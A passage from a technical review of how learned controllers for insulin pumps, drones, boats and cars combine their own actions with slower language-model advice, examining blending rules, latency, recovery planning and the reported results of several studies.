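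The software spreads the adviser's dose over 15 minutes to get a rate, then combines it with the policy's rate under the three-part rule set out earlier. The adviser's rate gets 60% of the weight if the policy's spread is at least 0.05, and usually 50% below that. The policy acts alone only if its spread is at most 0.01 and the two rates differ by less than 0.01 U per minute, in which case blending would barely change the rate (by less than 0.006 U per minute). The software needs the adviser's answer to check whether the rates agree, so the intervention rate is 100%.

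Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL. The label formula gives 4 U before noise, or 0.267 U per minute over 15 minutes. Suppose also that the policy proposes 0.02 U per minute, slightly more than the simulator's nominal background rate of 1 U an hour, and that its spread is above 0.05. The blend is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.267 = 0.168 U per minute, more than eight times what the policy proposed.

The fixed safety layer then limits each step's change to 0.03 U per minute. If the pump was running at 0.02, it goes to 0.05 now and takes five steps in total, or 15 minutes, to reach 0.168. If both proposals stay the same, it would deliver about 1.6 U in that time, compared with 0.3 U under the policy alone.

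Besides stopping insulin below 90 mg/dL, the layer caps the rate at 0.02 between 90 and 110, and at 0.10 for half an hour after a reading below 70. The published limit on how fast the rate can change applies to decreases as well as increases, and Lops and colleagues do not specify whether a stop overrides it. If it doesn't, the rate takes 18 minutes to fall from 0.168 to zero, and the pump delivers another 1.2 U in that time.

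### Whether the spread could work as a trigger

Lops and colleagues write that the spread grows after unannounced meals or when the sensor is noisy, so the adviser gets more weight when the policy is performing poorly. They call the spread "dispersion" rather than "epistemic uncertainty". But with the software they used, it probably didn't depend on the patient's state at all.

They trained the policy with a standard library, Stable-Baselines3. In its default code (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.distributions*), the network calculates the average action from the state, but the spread is a single learned number that is the same in every state. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes the same design in OpenAI's PPO code. This spread is fixed after training, so it can't indicate an unusual meal.

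The spread would also have been far above the threshold. It starts at 1.0 by default, according to the Stable-Baselines3 manual page *PPO*. The policy trained for sixteen simulated days, or about 7,680 steps. At the default of one update per 2,048 steps, that makes four updates. Each update makes ten passes through 32 small batches, so training makes 1,280 adjustments in total. With the reported learning rate of 0.0003, each adjustment moves the logarithm of the spread by roughly 0.0003 at most. The logarithm could therefore fall by about 0.38 over training, which leaves a spread of about 0.68, but it would have to fall by 3.0 for the spread to reach 0.05.

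If the researchers kept these defaults, the controller used the 60% branch at every step, and the gate was a fixed mixture. The learning settings they list match the defaults. But they may have used the library's state-dependent spread, or a smaller starting value, without mentioning it. They logged the spread at every step, so a count of how often each branch applied would show whether the mixture was fixed.

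### Ten virtual adults

Lops and colleagues took their ten virtual adults from a standard diabetes simulator. Each of the 20 simulated days had three meals, whose size and timing varied somewhat at random. The table compares the policy alone (with the safety layer) to the blended controller, on average and for six of the patients.

| Patient | Time in range, policy | Time in range, blend | Time below 70, policy | Time below 70, blend | Daily insulin, policy | Daily insulin, blend |
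|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 71.8% | 86.0% | 5.3% | 2.4% | 49.6 U | 56.9 U |
| Adult 004 | 61.4% | 94.9% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 38.3 U | 71.4 U |
| Adult 005 | 72.7% | 74.2% | 0.3% | 11.3% | 56.9 U | 56.2 U |
| Adult 007 | 65.3% | 84.5% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 42.7 U | 38.5 U |
| Adult 008 | 94.4% | 77.0% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 44.8 U | 42.8 U |
| Adult 009 | 57.8% | 94.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 55.2 U | 63.4 U |
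| Adult 010 | 63.9% | 84.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 55.0 U | 51.1 U |

The average improvement is large, at more than three extra hours in range each day. Most of it came from reducing high glucose. Adult 004 accounts for about 70% of the total reduction in low glucose. Among the other nine, average time below range fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

The blend was dangerous for adult 005, whose time below range rose from about 4 minutes a day to 2.7 hours. How dangerous depends on how low the glucose went, and the results table does not include minimum glucose. Time with high glucose fell by even more, so this patient's time in range rose slightly, and adult 005 counts as a success on the headline measure. Adult 008, who had the best result of the ten under the policy alone, lost more than four hours a day in range under the blend, nearly all of it to high glucose. The published glucose traces show adults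 003, 006 and 009, but neither of these patients. Adults 006 and 009 had the largest gains of the ten.

A separate safety analysis in the study checks whether the dose moved in the right direction when a safety rule fired. For the rule that stops insulin at low glucose, it did almost every time. This is reassuring about the code, but it isn't evidence that the language model helps, because the rule belongs to the fixed safety layer, which the policy also had without the language model.

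### What produced the improvement

The adviser's training labels all follow a straight line, and fine-tuning pushes the model towards reproducing it. If the fine-tuning worked, replacing the adviser with one line of code should give almost the same results; otherwise, the code would avoid errors in the adviser's doses. Lops and colleagues describe the adviser as a source of clinical knowledge, and general medical knowledge from Falcon's original training may have survived and helped, but the study doesn't test this.

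The formula could also run the pump without the policy. It would then be a proportional controller, delivering 0.0033 U per minute for each mg/dL above 100. At a glucose of 105 mg/dL, it would deliver the simulator's nominal background rate. It might do badly alone because it doesn't account for insulin that is already active. At a steady 180 mg/dL, it would keep giving 16 U an hour while earlier doses were still taking effect. The adviser has the same weakness, and a separate rule limits it to one correction an hour.

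The study's conventional baseline, a PID controller, doesn't answer the question. It responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change, and it kept glucose in range only 59.2% of the time. Its proportional setting was the simulator's default of 0.001, which is less than a third of the formula's if the units are the same. Lops and colleagues note that commercial pumps use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose before choosing a dose, but they did not test a controller of that kind.

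Simple dosing rules can compete with learned controllers. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy a PPO policy's doses, then replaced the policy with the copy. In ten virtual adults, time in range was 73.5% with the copy, 69.1% with the PPO policy and 69.8% with a standard clinical dosing rule, which received meal information that the other two lacked. The clinical rule had the fewest catastrophic readings (below 40 or above 600 mg/dL), at 0.35%, compared with 1.60% for the copy and 2.79% for the PPO policy.

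Surprisingly, the Llama copy beat the original PPO policy, probably because a fixed safety layer checked Llama's doses. Sarkar's comparison has no row for the PPO policy with the same layer. A note under the results also describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper, so the rows may not all come from the same runs.

Another possible explanation for the blend's success is that it delivered more insulin, as Lops and colleagues acknowledge. Average daily insulin rose by 15%, and larger doses alone could improve a policy that gives too little. But extra insulin can't explain all of the improvement, because adults 007 and 010 gained about 20 percentage points of time in range with less insulin than before.

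The insulin figures are hard to believe. With the same meals, Adult 004 received nearly twice as much insulin under the blend, yet went from five hours a day of low glucose to none. The PID controller averaged 20.7 U a day, a little over a third as much as the blend, yet average glucose was almost the same under both. Better timing can prevent highs and lows, but it is difficult to see how it could offset differences of that size. Adults 004 and 009 also have identical results under the blend for time in, below and above range, including the spreads. That may be a copying error, and it affects two of the three largest gains.

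The policy was also barely trained. It had 7,680 steps and four updates, while the library's introductory example, which balances a pole on a cart, uses 25,000 steps and its robot benchmarks use 2 million. A policy with so little training is easy to improve. The improvement might shrink or vanish with a policy trained to convergence, as the advantage of advice did in the longer BabyAI run.

Three more tests on the same simulated days would distinguish between most of these explanations: replacing the adviser with the label formula, running the formula alone with the safety layer, and running a fully trained policy with and without the adviser. These tests would take little compute because none needs a larger language model.

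### When an average is less safe than either action

Blending looks cautious because it moderates both proposals. Whether it is depends on the shape of the set of safe actions.

A blend of two safe actions can be unsafe when unsafe actions lie between them. In the earlier example of two controllers that steer opposite ways around an obstacle, suppose the obstacle extends 1 metre to either side of the car's path and each controller would shift the car by 2 metres. A plain average doesn't shift the car at all, and a 40/60 blend shifts it only 0.4 metres, so the car hits the obstacle in both cases. To get past, one controller needs more than 75% of the weight.

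*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes this problem for robots that blend a human operator's commands with their own. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found it in tests of a robot arm. When the two commands pointed to opposite sides of an obstacle, the arm hit it, even though either command alone would have avoided it and the simulated human was steering almost perfectly.

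If 1 U and 3 U of insulin are both safe at some moment, so is any dose between them. But a controller acts repeatedly, and blending can fail over time even when each action looks reasonable. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) gives an example with three linked quantities and two controllers. Either controller alone brings any disturbance back to zero within three steps, but with the average of the two, the disturbance can grow by a factor of about 2.2 at every step. This happens because each controller relies on its corrections being carried out in full, and the average carries out only half of each. The example shows that blending two safe controllers doesn't guarantee a safe result, though it doesn't show that the insulin blend is unstable.

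The more immediate danger for insulin is that blending weakens a correct decision to stop delivery. Suppose that glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling fast, with plenty of insulin still active. The policy receives the trend and the active insulin and proposes zero, but the adviser receives neither, and the label formula gives 1 U, or 0.067 U per minute. The 40/60 blend is 0.04 U per minute, more than twice the nominal background rate, and the safety layer allows it because glucose is still above 110. Something like this might have happened to adult 005. Taking the lower of the two doses whenever glucose was falling would avoid the problem, but it would allow more high glucose if either controller dosed too little.

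### Giving the two controllers different jobs

Falcon-RW-1B's results are weak evidence of what current models can do. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested five much newer models on 212 simulated three-day tasks with hidden meals, exercise, illness and faulty equipment. It scored each run from 0 to 100 on time in a tight glucose range, time below 70 and variability. Claude Opus 5.5, deciding once an hour, scored 73.5. OpenAPS, an open-source rule-based controller that some patients use, scored 71.2, deciding every 15 minutes. The other four models scored between 66.3 and 70.6, but all five scored slightly better than OpenAPS on avoiding low glucose.

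In three further cases, Li and colleagues divided the work between Claude and a conventional controller instead of averaging their doses. The conventional controller made frequent small adjustments to the background rate, and Claude handled larger doses, carbohydrates and equipment. Together they scored 3.6 to 13.4 points more than the conventional controller alone. They scored 4.6 and 2.5 points more than Claude alone in two cases and the same in the third. Glucose did not fall below 70 mg/dL in any run. Each case was run only once, and the conventional controller followed rules instead of a learned policy, but this division of labour makes better use of a language model than asking it for a number every 3 minutes.

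Claude's advantage seems to come partly from its ability to investigate. In one task, a faulty sensor read about 94 mg/dL. Claude ordered a fingerstick test, which showed 50, then gave the patient sugar and checked for the same fault the next morning. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS, which could only adjust insulin. *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?* (2025) found that prompting earlier models to reason about hidden events such as meals barely improved their dosing.

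Written reports helped when they contained information the sensors missed. For a patient with a leaking infusion site, adding free-text reports to the meal records raised Claude's score from 60.1 to 98.4. For a patient who exercised, the same addition raised it only from 96.3 to 97.9. Most of the benefit for that patient came from meal times and carbohydrate amounts, which an ordinary controller can use without reading text.

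Without those reports, Claude handled another leak badly. It replaced the infusion set only after nearly 13 hours, which restored delivery from 15% to 100%. When the leak came back on each of the next two days, Claude blamed unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 doses over the three days and never changed the set again. The patient spent 11% of the time in the target range, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. Neither controller had a fixed rule that called for a new infusion set after several doses had no effect. Such a rule would probably have caught the fault.

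## Drones: keeping safe options open until the language model answers

An insulin pump or a traffic light can wait a few seconds for a language model at little cost, but a drone keeps moving. At 5 metres per second, it travels 7.5 metres during an answer that takes 1.5 seconds. If it then has to stop, the total distance it needs is

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the latency and *a* is its maximum deceleration. The rover in the Simplex example needed 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If it first waits 1.5 seconds at full speed, it needs 5 metres, and most of that distance comes from the wait.

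If a controller plans in steps, the language model's latency must also be measured in steps. When an answer takes *t* seconds and each step lasts Δ*t* seconds, the latency is *K* = *t*/Δ*t* steps, rounded up. A 1.5-second answer takes 15 steps of 0.1 seconds, and a 4.3-second answer takes 86 steps of 0.05 seconds.

The same arithmetic shows how slow the model can be. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone flying through indoor corridors under hand-written rules, with advice from a vision-language model. The corridors left room for an error of 2.5 metres, and the drone flew at about 0.5 metres per second, so an answer had to arrive within 5 seconds. An 11-billion-parameter model answered in 3.3 seconds on a desktop graphics card but took 31.4 seconds on a laptop card, and the share of successful missions fell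 from 100% to 31%.

The 5-second limit may be too generous. At 0.5 metres per second, a drone covers about 16 metres in 31.4 seconds, but the largest error on the laptop was 35 metres. On the same laptop, the drone did better with a 1.8-billion-parameter model that answered in 2.4 seconds than with the one that took 31.4 seconds. It succeeded in 80% of missions with the faster model, even though the rules discarded about five in six of that model's answers because they were in the wrong format.

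### A fast check for unfamiliar scenes

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) presents AESOP, a drone controller that plans for the delay before the language model answers. Its base controller uses model predictive control rather than a learned policy. At each step, it uses a model of the drone's motion to plan *T* steps ahead, then executes only the first action.

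The trigger compares the current scene with a store of normal ones. An object detector lists what the camera sees, such as a drone on the landing box. The software puts this list into a prompt that also describes the robot and its task, and a small language model converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The software did the same in advance for *N* normal observations. If *e*ₜ is the current embedding and *e*ᵢ are the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

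$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A perfect match with any stored scene gives a score of −1, and less familiar scenes score higher. Most of the published tests use the five closest matches instead of just one.

The threshold is a quantile of the scores of the normal scenes:

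$$\tau = \min\Big\{q : \tfrac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : s_i \le q\} \ge \alpha\Big\}.$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of stored scene *i* against all the others, excluding itself because it would match perfectly. With 1,000 stored scenes and *α* = 0.95, the threshold is the 950th lowest score, so about 5% of new normal scenes will exceed it. At ten checks a second, there would be a false alarm every 2 seconds on average if the scenes were independent. Consecutive scenes look alike, so the false alarms would come in clusters.

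AESOP's trigger uses its own description of the camera image and doesn't depend on the controller's confidence. Unlike the entropy triggers in ASK and CoinRun, it can therefore respond to things the policy doesn't represent. But it detects only unfamiliarity, so a second model has to assess whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous.

When the score crosses the threshold, the software sends the scene description to a larger language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the tests. The model chooses whether the drone should continue or go to one of several recovery regions. A recovery region is a set of states in which the drone can stay indefinitely, such as being on the ground in an empty field.

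### Keeping the recovery regions reachable

The choice is useless if the drone has flown past the field by the time the model picks it. AESOP therefore plans several trajectories at once. Plan 0 is the normal flight, and each plan *i* in the set *Y* ends in recovery region *R*ᵢ. The planner minimises the cost of plan 0, subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
& x^i_{k+1} = f(x^i_k, u^i_k), \quad x^i_k \in X, \quad u^i_k \in U && \text{for every plan,}\\
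& x^i_{T+1} \in R_i && \text{for } i \in Y,\\
& u^i_0 = u^0_0 && \text{for } i \in Y,\\
& u^i_k = u^j_k \ \text{ for } 0 \le k < K && \text{for } i, j \in Y.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line requires every plan to be physically possible and stay within known limits, where *x* is the drone's state, *u* is the control input and *f* is the model of its motion. The second requires each recovery plan to reach its region in time. The third requires the normal flight plan and the recovery plans to share the same next action, so the drone can still follow a recovery plan after one more step of normal flight. The fourth requires all the recovery plans to be identical for *K* steps, so those steps don't depend on which region the language model will choose.

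Once *k* steps have passed since an alarm, the planner needs to keep the plans identical for only *K* − *k* more steps. When the language model's answer arrives, the drone follows the chosen branch or returns to normal flight.

Suppose a drone can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the nearer of two landing fields ends 4 metres ahead. If the answer were instant, the drone could approach at 4 metres per second and still stop in the field. If it has to hold its speed for 1.5 seconds while it waits, it can approach at only 2 metres per second, covering 3 metres during the wait and 1 while braking. The planner can also brake during the wait, as long as the drone can still reach the farther field before the plan ends. In the simulations, the drone slowed down and descended while it waited.

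Sometimes no shared sequence exists, for example when one region requires an immediate left turn and the other an immediate right turn. The planner then has to drop a region from the set. Sinha and colleagues prove that at least one region always remains reachable, but not that several do. If only one is left, the language model can choose only between going to that region and continuing.

The proof reuses the previous plan. If a recovery plan existed one step ago, the drone can form a valid plan for the current step by dropping the action it has just executed and adding one at the end that keeps it inside the recovery region. The drone therefore stays within its limits and reaches the chosen region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm, provided that a valid plan existed at the start, the motion model is exact and the answer arrives within *K* steps.

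The limits in *X* cover known things such as walls and top speed, but not the burning roof or the flock of birds that caused the alarm. During the wait, the drone could fly into the birds without violating any constraint, or land in a field full of people because the landing meets the planner's definition of safe.

### What a learned policy would need

A reinforcement-learning policy normally outputs one action, so there is no plan to constrain. To get the same protection, designers would need to add a backup controller for each recovery region and work out the set *S*ᵢ of states from which backup *i* can reach its region within the limits. They would also need a waiting manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover, that the drone can follow for *K* steps.

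Before executing the policy's action *a*, the gate would predict the next state *f*(*x*, *a*) and then the state after *K* steps of the waiting manoeuvre, written *W*ₖ below. It would accept the action only if

$$W_K\big(f(x,a)\big) \in \bigcap_{i \in Y} S_i$$

and the manoeuvre itself stayed within the limits. If an action failed this test, or the trigger fired, the drone would start the waiting manoeuvre, which the previous step's test had already shown to be safe. This is the Simplex architecture with time for an answer built in.

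Finding the sets *S*ᵢ is the difficult part. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard mathematical tools for this need a precise model of the environment and an explicit definition of failure. A rough calculation of distances and speeds is enough for a slow quadrotor that can hover, but a fast aircraft in wind needs much more.

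The monitoring half of AESOP transfers more easily to learned policies. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a fast check for erratic behaviour with a slower vision-language model that monitors the robot's progress. In one task, the pair caught every failure and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. However, a robot may no longer be able to recover by the time a failure is detected.

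### Accuracy of the fast check

On a computer designed for robots, the object detector takes 25 milliseconds and the smallest embedding model, MPNet, takes 28. Together they run about 19 times a second, which the paper rounds to 20. The planner takes another 23 milliseconds. GPT-4, queried over a network and reasoning step by step, took 18.9 seconds on average.

Sinha and colleagues compared these models on written scenes from an imaginary air taxi and on camera images from simulated driving. The driving scenes recreated two real failures, in which a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights confused cars. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal scenes passed as normal.

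| Model | Time per answer | Air taxi, accuracy | Driving, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings | 0.028 s | 93% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B embeddings | 0.32 s | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 18.9 s | 86% | 90% (GPT-4V, from images) |

The embedding check used a model with 110 million parameters and beat GPT-4 on the air-taxi scenes. But it had a large store of normal scenes, while GPT-4 had only a description of the robot and its task. Sinha and colleagues say the store would not fit in GPT-4's context window. Current models accept much longer prompts and could be given many of the same examples, so the comparison describes the models of 2024.

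The driving results also depend on a correction to the data. The object detector was often wrong about the simulator's artificial-looking images, so the researchers replaced its mistakes with the true objects before computing the embeddings. Without that correction, Mistral's accuracy was at most 70%. GPT-4V worked directly from the images, without the correction.

MPNet is fast enough for 19 checks a second but missed 31% of the driving anomalies. Mistral missed only 5%, but it takes more than ten times as long, which limits checks to about three a second.

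New surroundings caused more false alarms. When the store contained no scenes from the routes where the anomalies appeared, Mistral's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%. CLIP's rate rose from 5% to 57%, probably because CLIP computes embeddings directly from images and reacted to the unfamiliar scenery. The check also needs observations that make sense as text. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) tried it on a robotic crane and found that the language model could barely tell raw joint readings apart, so the researchers translated speeds into phrases such as "very slow".

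### Whether the slow model improves safety

AESOP consults the language model mainly to avoid needless diversions. A simpler gate could skip the model and divert to a recovery region after every alarm. On unfamiliar air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a diversion in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 82% and 28%.

Compared with always diverting, GPT-4 lets the aircraft continue towards 11% of the dangers that the fast check has caught, but it cancels 90% of the needless diversions. If 1 alarm in 20 is a real danger, then in 2,000 alarms GPT-4 would dismiss 11 of the 100 dangers and cancel 1,710 of the 1,900 needless diversions. That is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 155 times as bad as a needless diversion. That might be true for a parcel drone over empty fields, but it would not be for an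 air taxi with passengers.

This calculation treats all recovery regions as equally good. If one of the landing sites is on fire, the model could improve safety by choosing another, but the test on air-taxi scenes scored only the decision whether to divert, not the choice of landing site.

A harmless object can also trigger the check again as soon as the model has dismissed it, because it still isn't in the store of normal scenes. Each new call slows the drone and adds another risk of a needless landing. Sinha and colleagues suggest adding dismissed anomalies to that store. This would stop the repeated calls, but if the model wrongly dismissed a real danger, the check could then fail to flag it again.

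### Simulated and real flights

The main test of the planner used 500 simulated quadrotor flights, with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment in each. All three planners used the same fast check and language model, and the simulation allowed up to 1.5 seconds for an answer.

| Planner | Flights that reached the region chosen by the language model |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer arrives | 15% |
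| Keeps recoveries reachable but ignores latency | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

In one flight with the second planner, two grassy fields were reachable when the alarm went off. The drone kept flying while the language model ran. By the time the model chose a field, the drone could reach only a rooftop and a parking lot, and it crash-landed.

By the 3/*n* rule, 500 successes limit AESOP's failure rate to about 0.6% under these conditions. This limit is less informative than it sounds, because the proof already guarantees success when the motion model is right and the language model answers on time. The test counts a flight as successful if the drone reaches the region the language model chose, whether or not the choice was sensible.

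The comparison lacks a planner that stops and hovers when the alarm goes off. The drone was limited to 1.5 metres per second along each axis. Decelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it could stop from that speed in about 0.6 metres, then wait for the language model's answer and plan a route from there. Such a planner might have done nearly as well as AESOP. The advantage of keeping several plans open should be larger for a winged aircraft, which can't hover.

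The 1.5-second limit is also hard to reconcile with the timing tests. Sinha and colleagues took it from another group's experience using GPT-4 with a conversational prompt. With their own prompt and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, nearly five times as long as the simulation's 4-second plan. The simulated flights therefore don't show that AESOP could use GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, which judged the dangers best.

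The real flights used GPT-3.5, which took an average of 3.1 seconds to respond. A quadrotor flew towards a red box at less than 1 metre per second, with a blue box and a holding zone as its recovery regions. When another drone occupied the red box, the quadrotor landed on the blue one, and when both were occupied, it went to the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground made it slow down, but the language model correctly returned an instruction to continue. The published results don't include success rates for these flights, so they show that the parts work together but not how reliably.

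### Faster monitors and earlier questions

Later systems have reduced the wait. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model alongside a car's normal controller. They tested the model on public sets of road images and videos, not in a car. They cut the time per answer from about 25 seconds to 0.5 seconds by compressing the model and speeding up its calculations. A car at 54 kilometres an hour still covers 7.5 metres in that time. The model also reads five frames taken a second apart and starts a new set every 2 seconds, so a hazard may go unseen for longer than half a second. Compression can itself be dangerous, because with one common method the model caught only 10.6% of the anomalies in video.

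*RC-NF* (2026) takes the language model out of the fast loop and instead trains a small model on normal robot movements to flag unlikely ones. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that this takes under 100 milliseconds. The small model can detect that a robot's arm is off course, but it lacks the general knowledge to decide how to respond.

Ganai and colleagues, who include some of AESOP's designers, moved the slow reasoning to before the alarm. During normal flight, their system FORTRESS uses a vision-language model to identify possible landing places, which takes 5.8 seconds, and a language model to predict what could go wrong, which takes 4 to 16 seconds, and stores the results. When an alarm goes off, an embedding model checks nearby objects against the stored list of dangers in about 0.01 seconds, and a planner finds a route around the dangerous ones. This removes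 two of AESOP's weaknesses, since nobody has to mark the recovery regions by hand and the route avoids hazards that the known limits leave out.

FORTRESS still involves a wait, because its planner takes 1.3 seconds on average, close to the 1.5 seconds that AESOP's simulation allowed for the language model. A landing place that was empty when the model chose it may also have since filled with people. On data from a walking robot, the stored list distinguished safe from unsafe scenes with a balanced accuracy of 90%, compared with 87% for o3-mini, a reasoning model queried at runtime. The 90% came from the best of three embedding models. The other two scored 73% and 66%, and the best one for this robot was the worst for a simulated car.

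Another approach is to ask a narrower question. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) consult a vision-language model only after something has pushed a drone off course, and ask what caused it. In simulated warehouses, asking about possible hazards every 4 seconds produced 30 to 40 suspected causes in a 40-second flight, although the flight had only one real cause. Asking only after the disturbance gave a precision of 83% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system stores the cause and later steers the drone around similar objects. This suits hazards that a drone can survive once, such as a gust from a fan, but not a power line.

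### Late answers and lost connections

AESOP's guarantee ends after *K* steps. The recovery plans then separate, so a drone still waiting for the language model's answer has to commit to one without knowing which the model would choose. For the real flights, Sinha and colleagues timed 500 calls and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of them. No answer was late in the flights, but with a 5% chance of each answer being late, even 14 calls would have about a 50% chance of producing no late answers. A larger *K* would cover more slow answers, but the drone would have to keep its options open for longer and fly more cautiously.

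Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do after a timeout. A simple solution is to choose a default region in advance, always keep it reachable, and go there if *K* steps pass without an answer. A late answer would then cause a needless diversion at worst, unless the default region was itself the dangerous one. If a late answer names another region, the drone should ignore it unless the planner confirms that the region is still reachable.

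A lost connection affects the controller in the same way as an answer that never arrives, so the same default covers it. But call times measured in a laboratory are little help in predicting how often connections will be lost. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) warns that a drone relying on a remote model may lose its connection during the emergency itself. An onboard model avoids this problem but has to be small, and the laptop results from Sodre and colleagues show how slow a model can be when it doesn't fit the hardware.

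An attacker could also slow the model down by showing it a scene that makes it reason at length. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends setting hard limits on time and output length, and switching to a shorter or simpler decision when the model approaches them. It is often clear early on that an answer will be long, so the controller may not have to wait for the full limit.

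### The wrong recovery region

If the language model picks a bad region, AESOP's planner will fly the drone there as reliably as to a good one. The best evidence on how often models choose badly comes from *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), which adapted AESOP's pattern for a small vessel in a harbour. After an alarm, a vision-language model picks one of up to 15 short paths across open water or holds position until a human operator takes over. The boat also holds position after a timeout, a network error or an unreadable answer.

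At least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable in each of 40 scenes with a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or a warning sign. GPT-5 made an acceptable choice in 68% of the scenes at a low reasoning setting, taking 16 seconds, and in 60% at its minimal setting, taking under 7 seconds. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of the scenes, and always taking the rightmost path was acceptable in 50%. The model did better than either fixed rule at both settings, but the margins are uncertain with only 40 scenes.

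The models described the scenes better than they acted on them. In a separate test that scored written descriptions from 0 to 1, the best models averaged 0.87. Most of the low scores involved small diver's flags and distant swimmers. A model could recognise a hazard, recommend keeping clear of it and still choose a path that people judged unacceptable.

Holding position is a sensible default for a boat, but it isn't always safe. In ten simulated fire scenes, GPT-5's choices moved the boat an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire in a minute. The results ranged from almost 1 metre closer to 19.5 metres farther away.

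## Road driving: when to query, reuse or ignore the language model

A car in traffic usually has to keep driving while a language model works, so many driving systems use a fast–slow planner. A small learned planner produces a new path at every frame, and a language model supplies guidance less often. The planner keeps using the latest guidance until an update arrives. This guidance is typically a list of numbers from inside the language model that shifts the planned path. The language model doesn't choose an action, so it doesn't override the planner in the strict sense.

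*ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a gate to choose at every frame whether to query the language model, reuse its last guidance or ignore that guidance. Only the gate learned by reinforcement learning, while the base policy learned by imitating human drivers.

### The planner under the gate

Ang and colleagues added their gate to AsyncDriver, which Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving*. AsyncDriver's fast planner, GameFormer, uses the map and the recent movements of nearby road users to plan the next 8 seconds. The language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, receives the same information plus a list of route instructions, and an extra layer feeds the model's output into the planner.

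The main test, Hard20, has 279 simulated scenes of 14 types from nuPlan, a large set of recorded driving. Chen and colleagues chose the scenes on which PDM, a leading rule-based planner, did worst. Each scene lasts about 15 seconds at 10 frames a second, and the other vehicles react to the car. The score is

$$\frac{5\,P + 5\,T + 4\,L + 2\,C}{16} \times \text{collision} \times \text{road} \times \text{direction} \times \text{moving},$$

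where *P* is progress, *T* is a safe time to collision, *L* is obeying the speed limit and *C* is comfort. The multipliers are for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making some progress. Hitting another vehicle therefore reduces a scene's score to zero. One scene that goes from zero to perfect raises the average by 0.36 points out of 100.

GameFormer scored 62.05 alone and 65.00 with Llama running at every frame. When Chen and colleagues replaced Llama with a network of the same width that had never been trained on text, the score was 63.59. About half of the improvement therefore came from the extra network and its training on driving data, rather than from Llama's training on text.

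### Equivalent, effective and failure intervals

Ang and colleagues describe the gate's task using three kinds of interval, including the equivalent interval and the effective interval. An equivalent interval is a period after a query in which a new query would return nearly the same guidance, or guidance that leads to nearly the same steering and speed. An effective interval is the period in which the planner uses a piece of guidance before refreshing it. If the effective interval is much longer than the equivalent one, the planner is relying on stale guidance, and if it is much shorter, the system is wasting queries.

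A failure interval is a period in which querying makes the driving worse. The test for a query at frame *t* is

$$\Delta J_t = J(\text{query at } t) - J(\text{no query at } t) < -\tau,$$

where *J* combines safety, progress and comfort, and *τ* is a tolerance. This is the idea of the value of advice from the BabyAI experiments, applied to advice that can do harm. A simulator can run the same moment both ways, but a car on the road can't, so the gate has to learn to predict the difference.

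In one simulated episode on a straight road, AsyncDriver queried Llama at every frame and the car crashed. With the gate, it queried Llama only at frames 0, 22 and 89, and the car avoided the crash. Ang and colleagues found that new queries would have made little difference up to frame 25, and that Llama's guidance was harmful from frame 25 to frame 40. The episode shows that a failure interval can cause a crash, but Ang and colleagues chose it as an illustration and don't report how common failure intervals are.

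### How the gate learned

The gate's inputs are a summary of the scene, the similarity between that summary and the last guidance, and the time since the last query. A small recurrent network retains information from earlier frames. The system always queries the language model on the first frame of a scene, so that there is guidance to reuse.

No one knows the best choice at each frame, so Ang and colleagues started with rough labels. They ran 60 training scenes of each type under eight schedules: a query every 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 frames, or no queries. For each scene, the gate learned to copy the schedule with the highest score. None of these schedules uses guidance for a while and then ignores it, so the gate had to learn to do that in the next stage.

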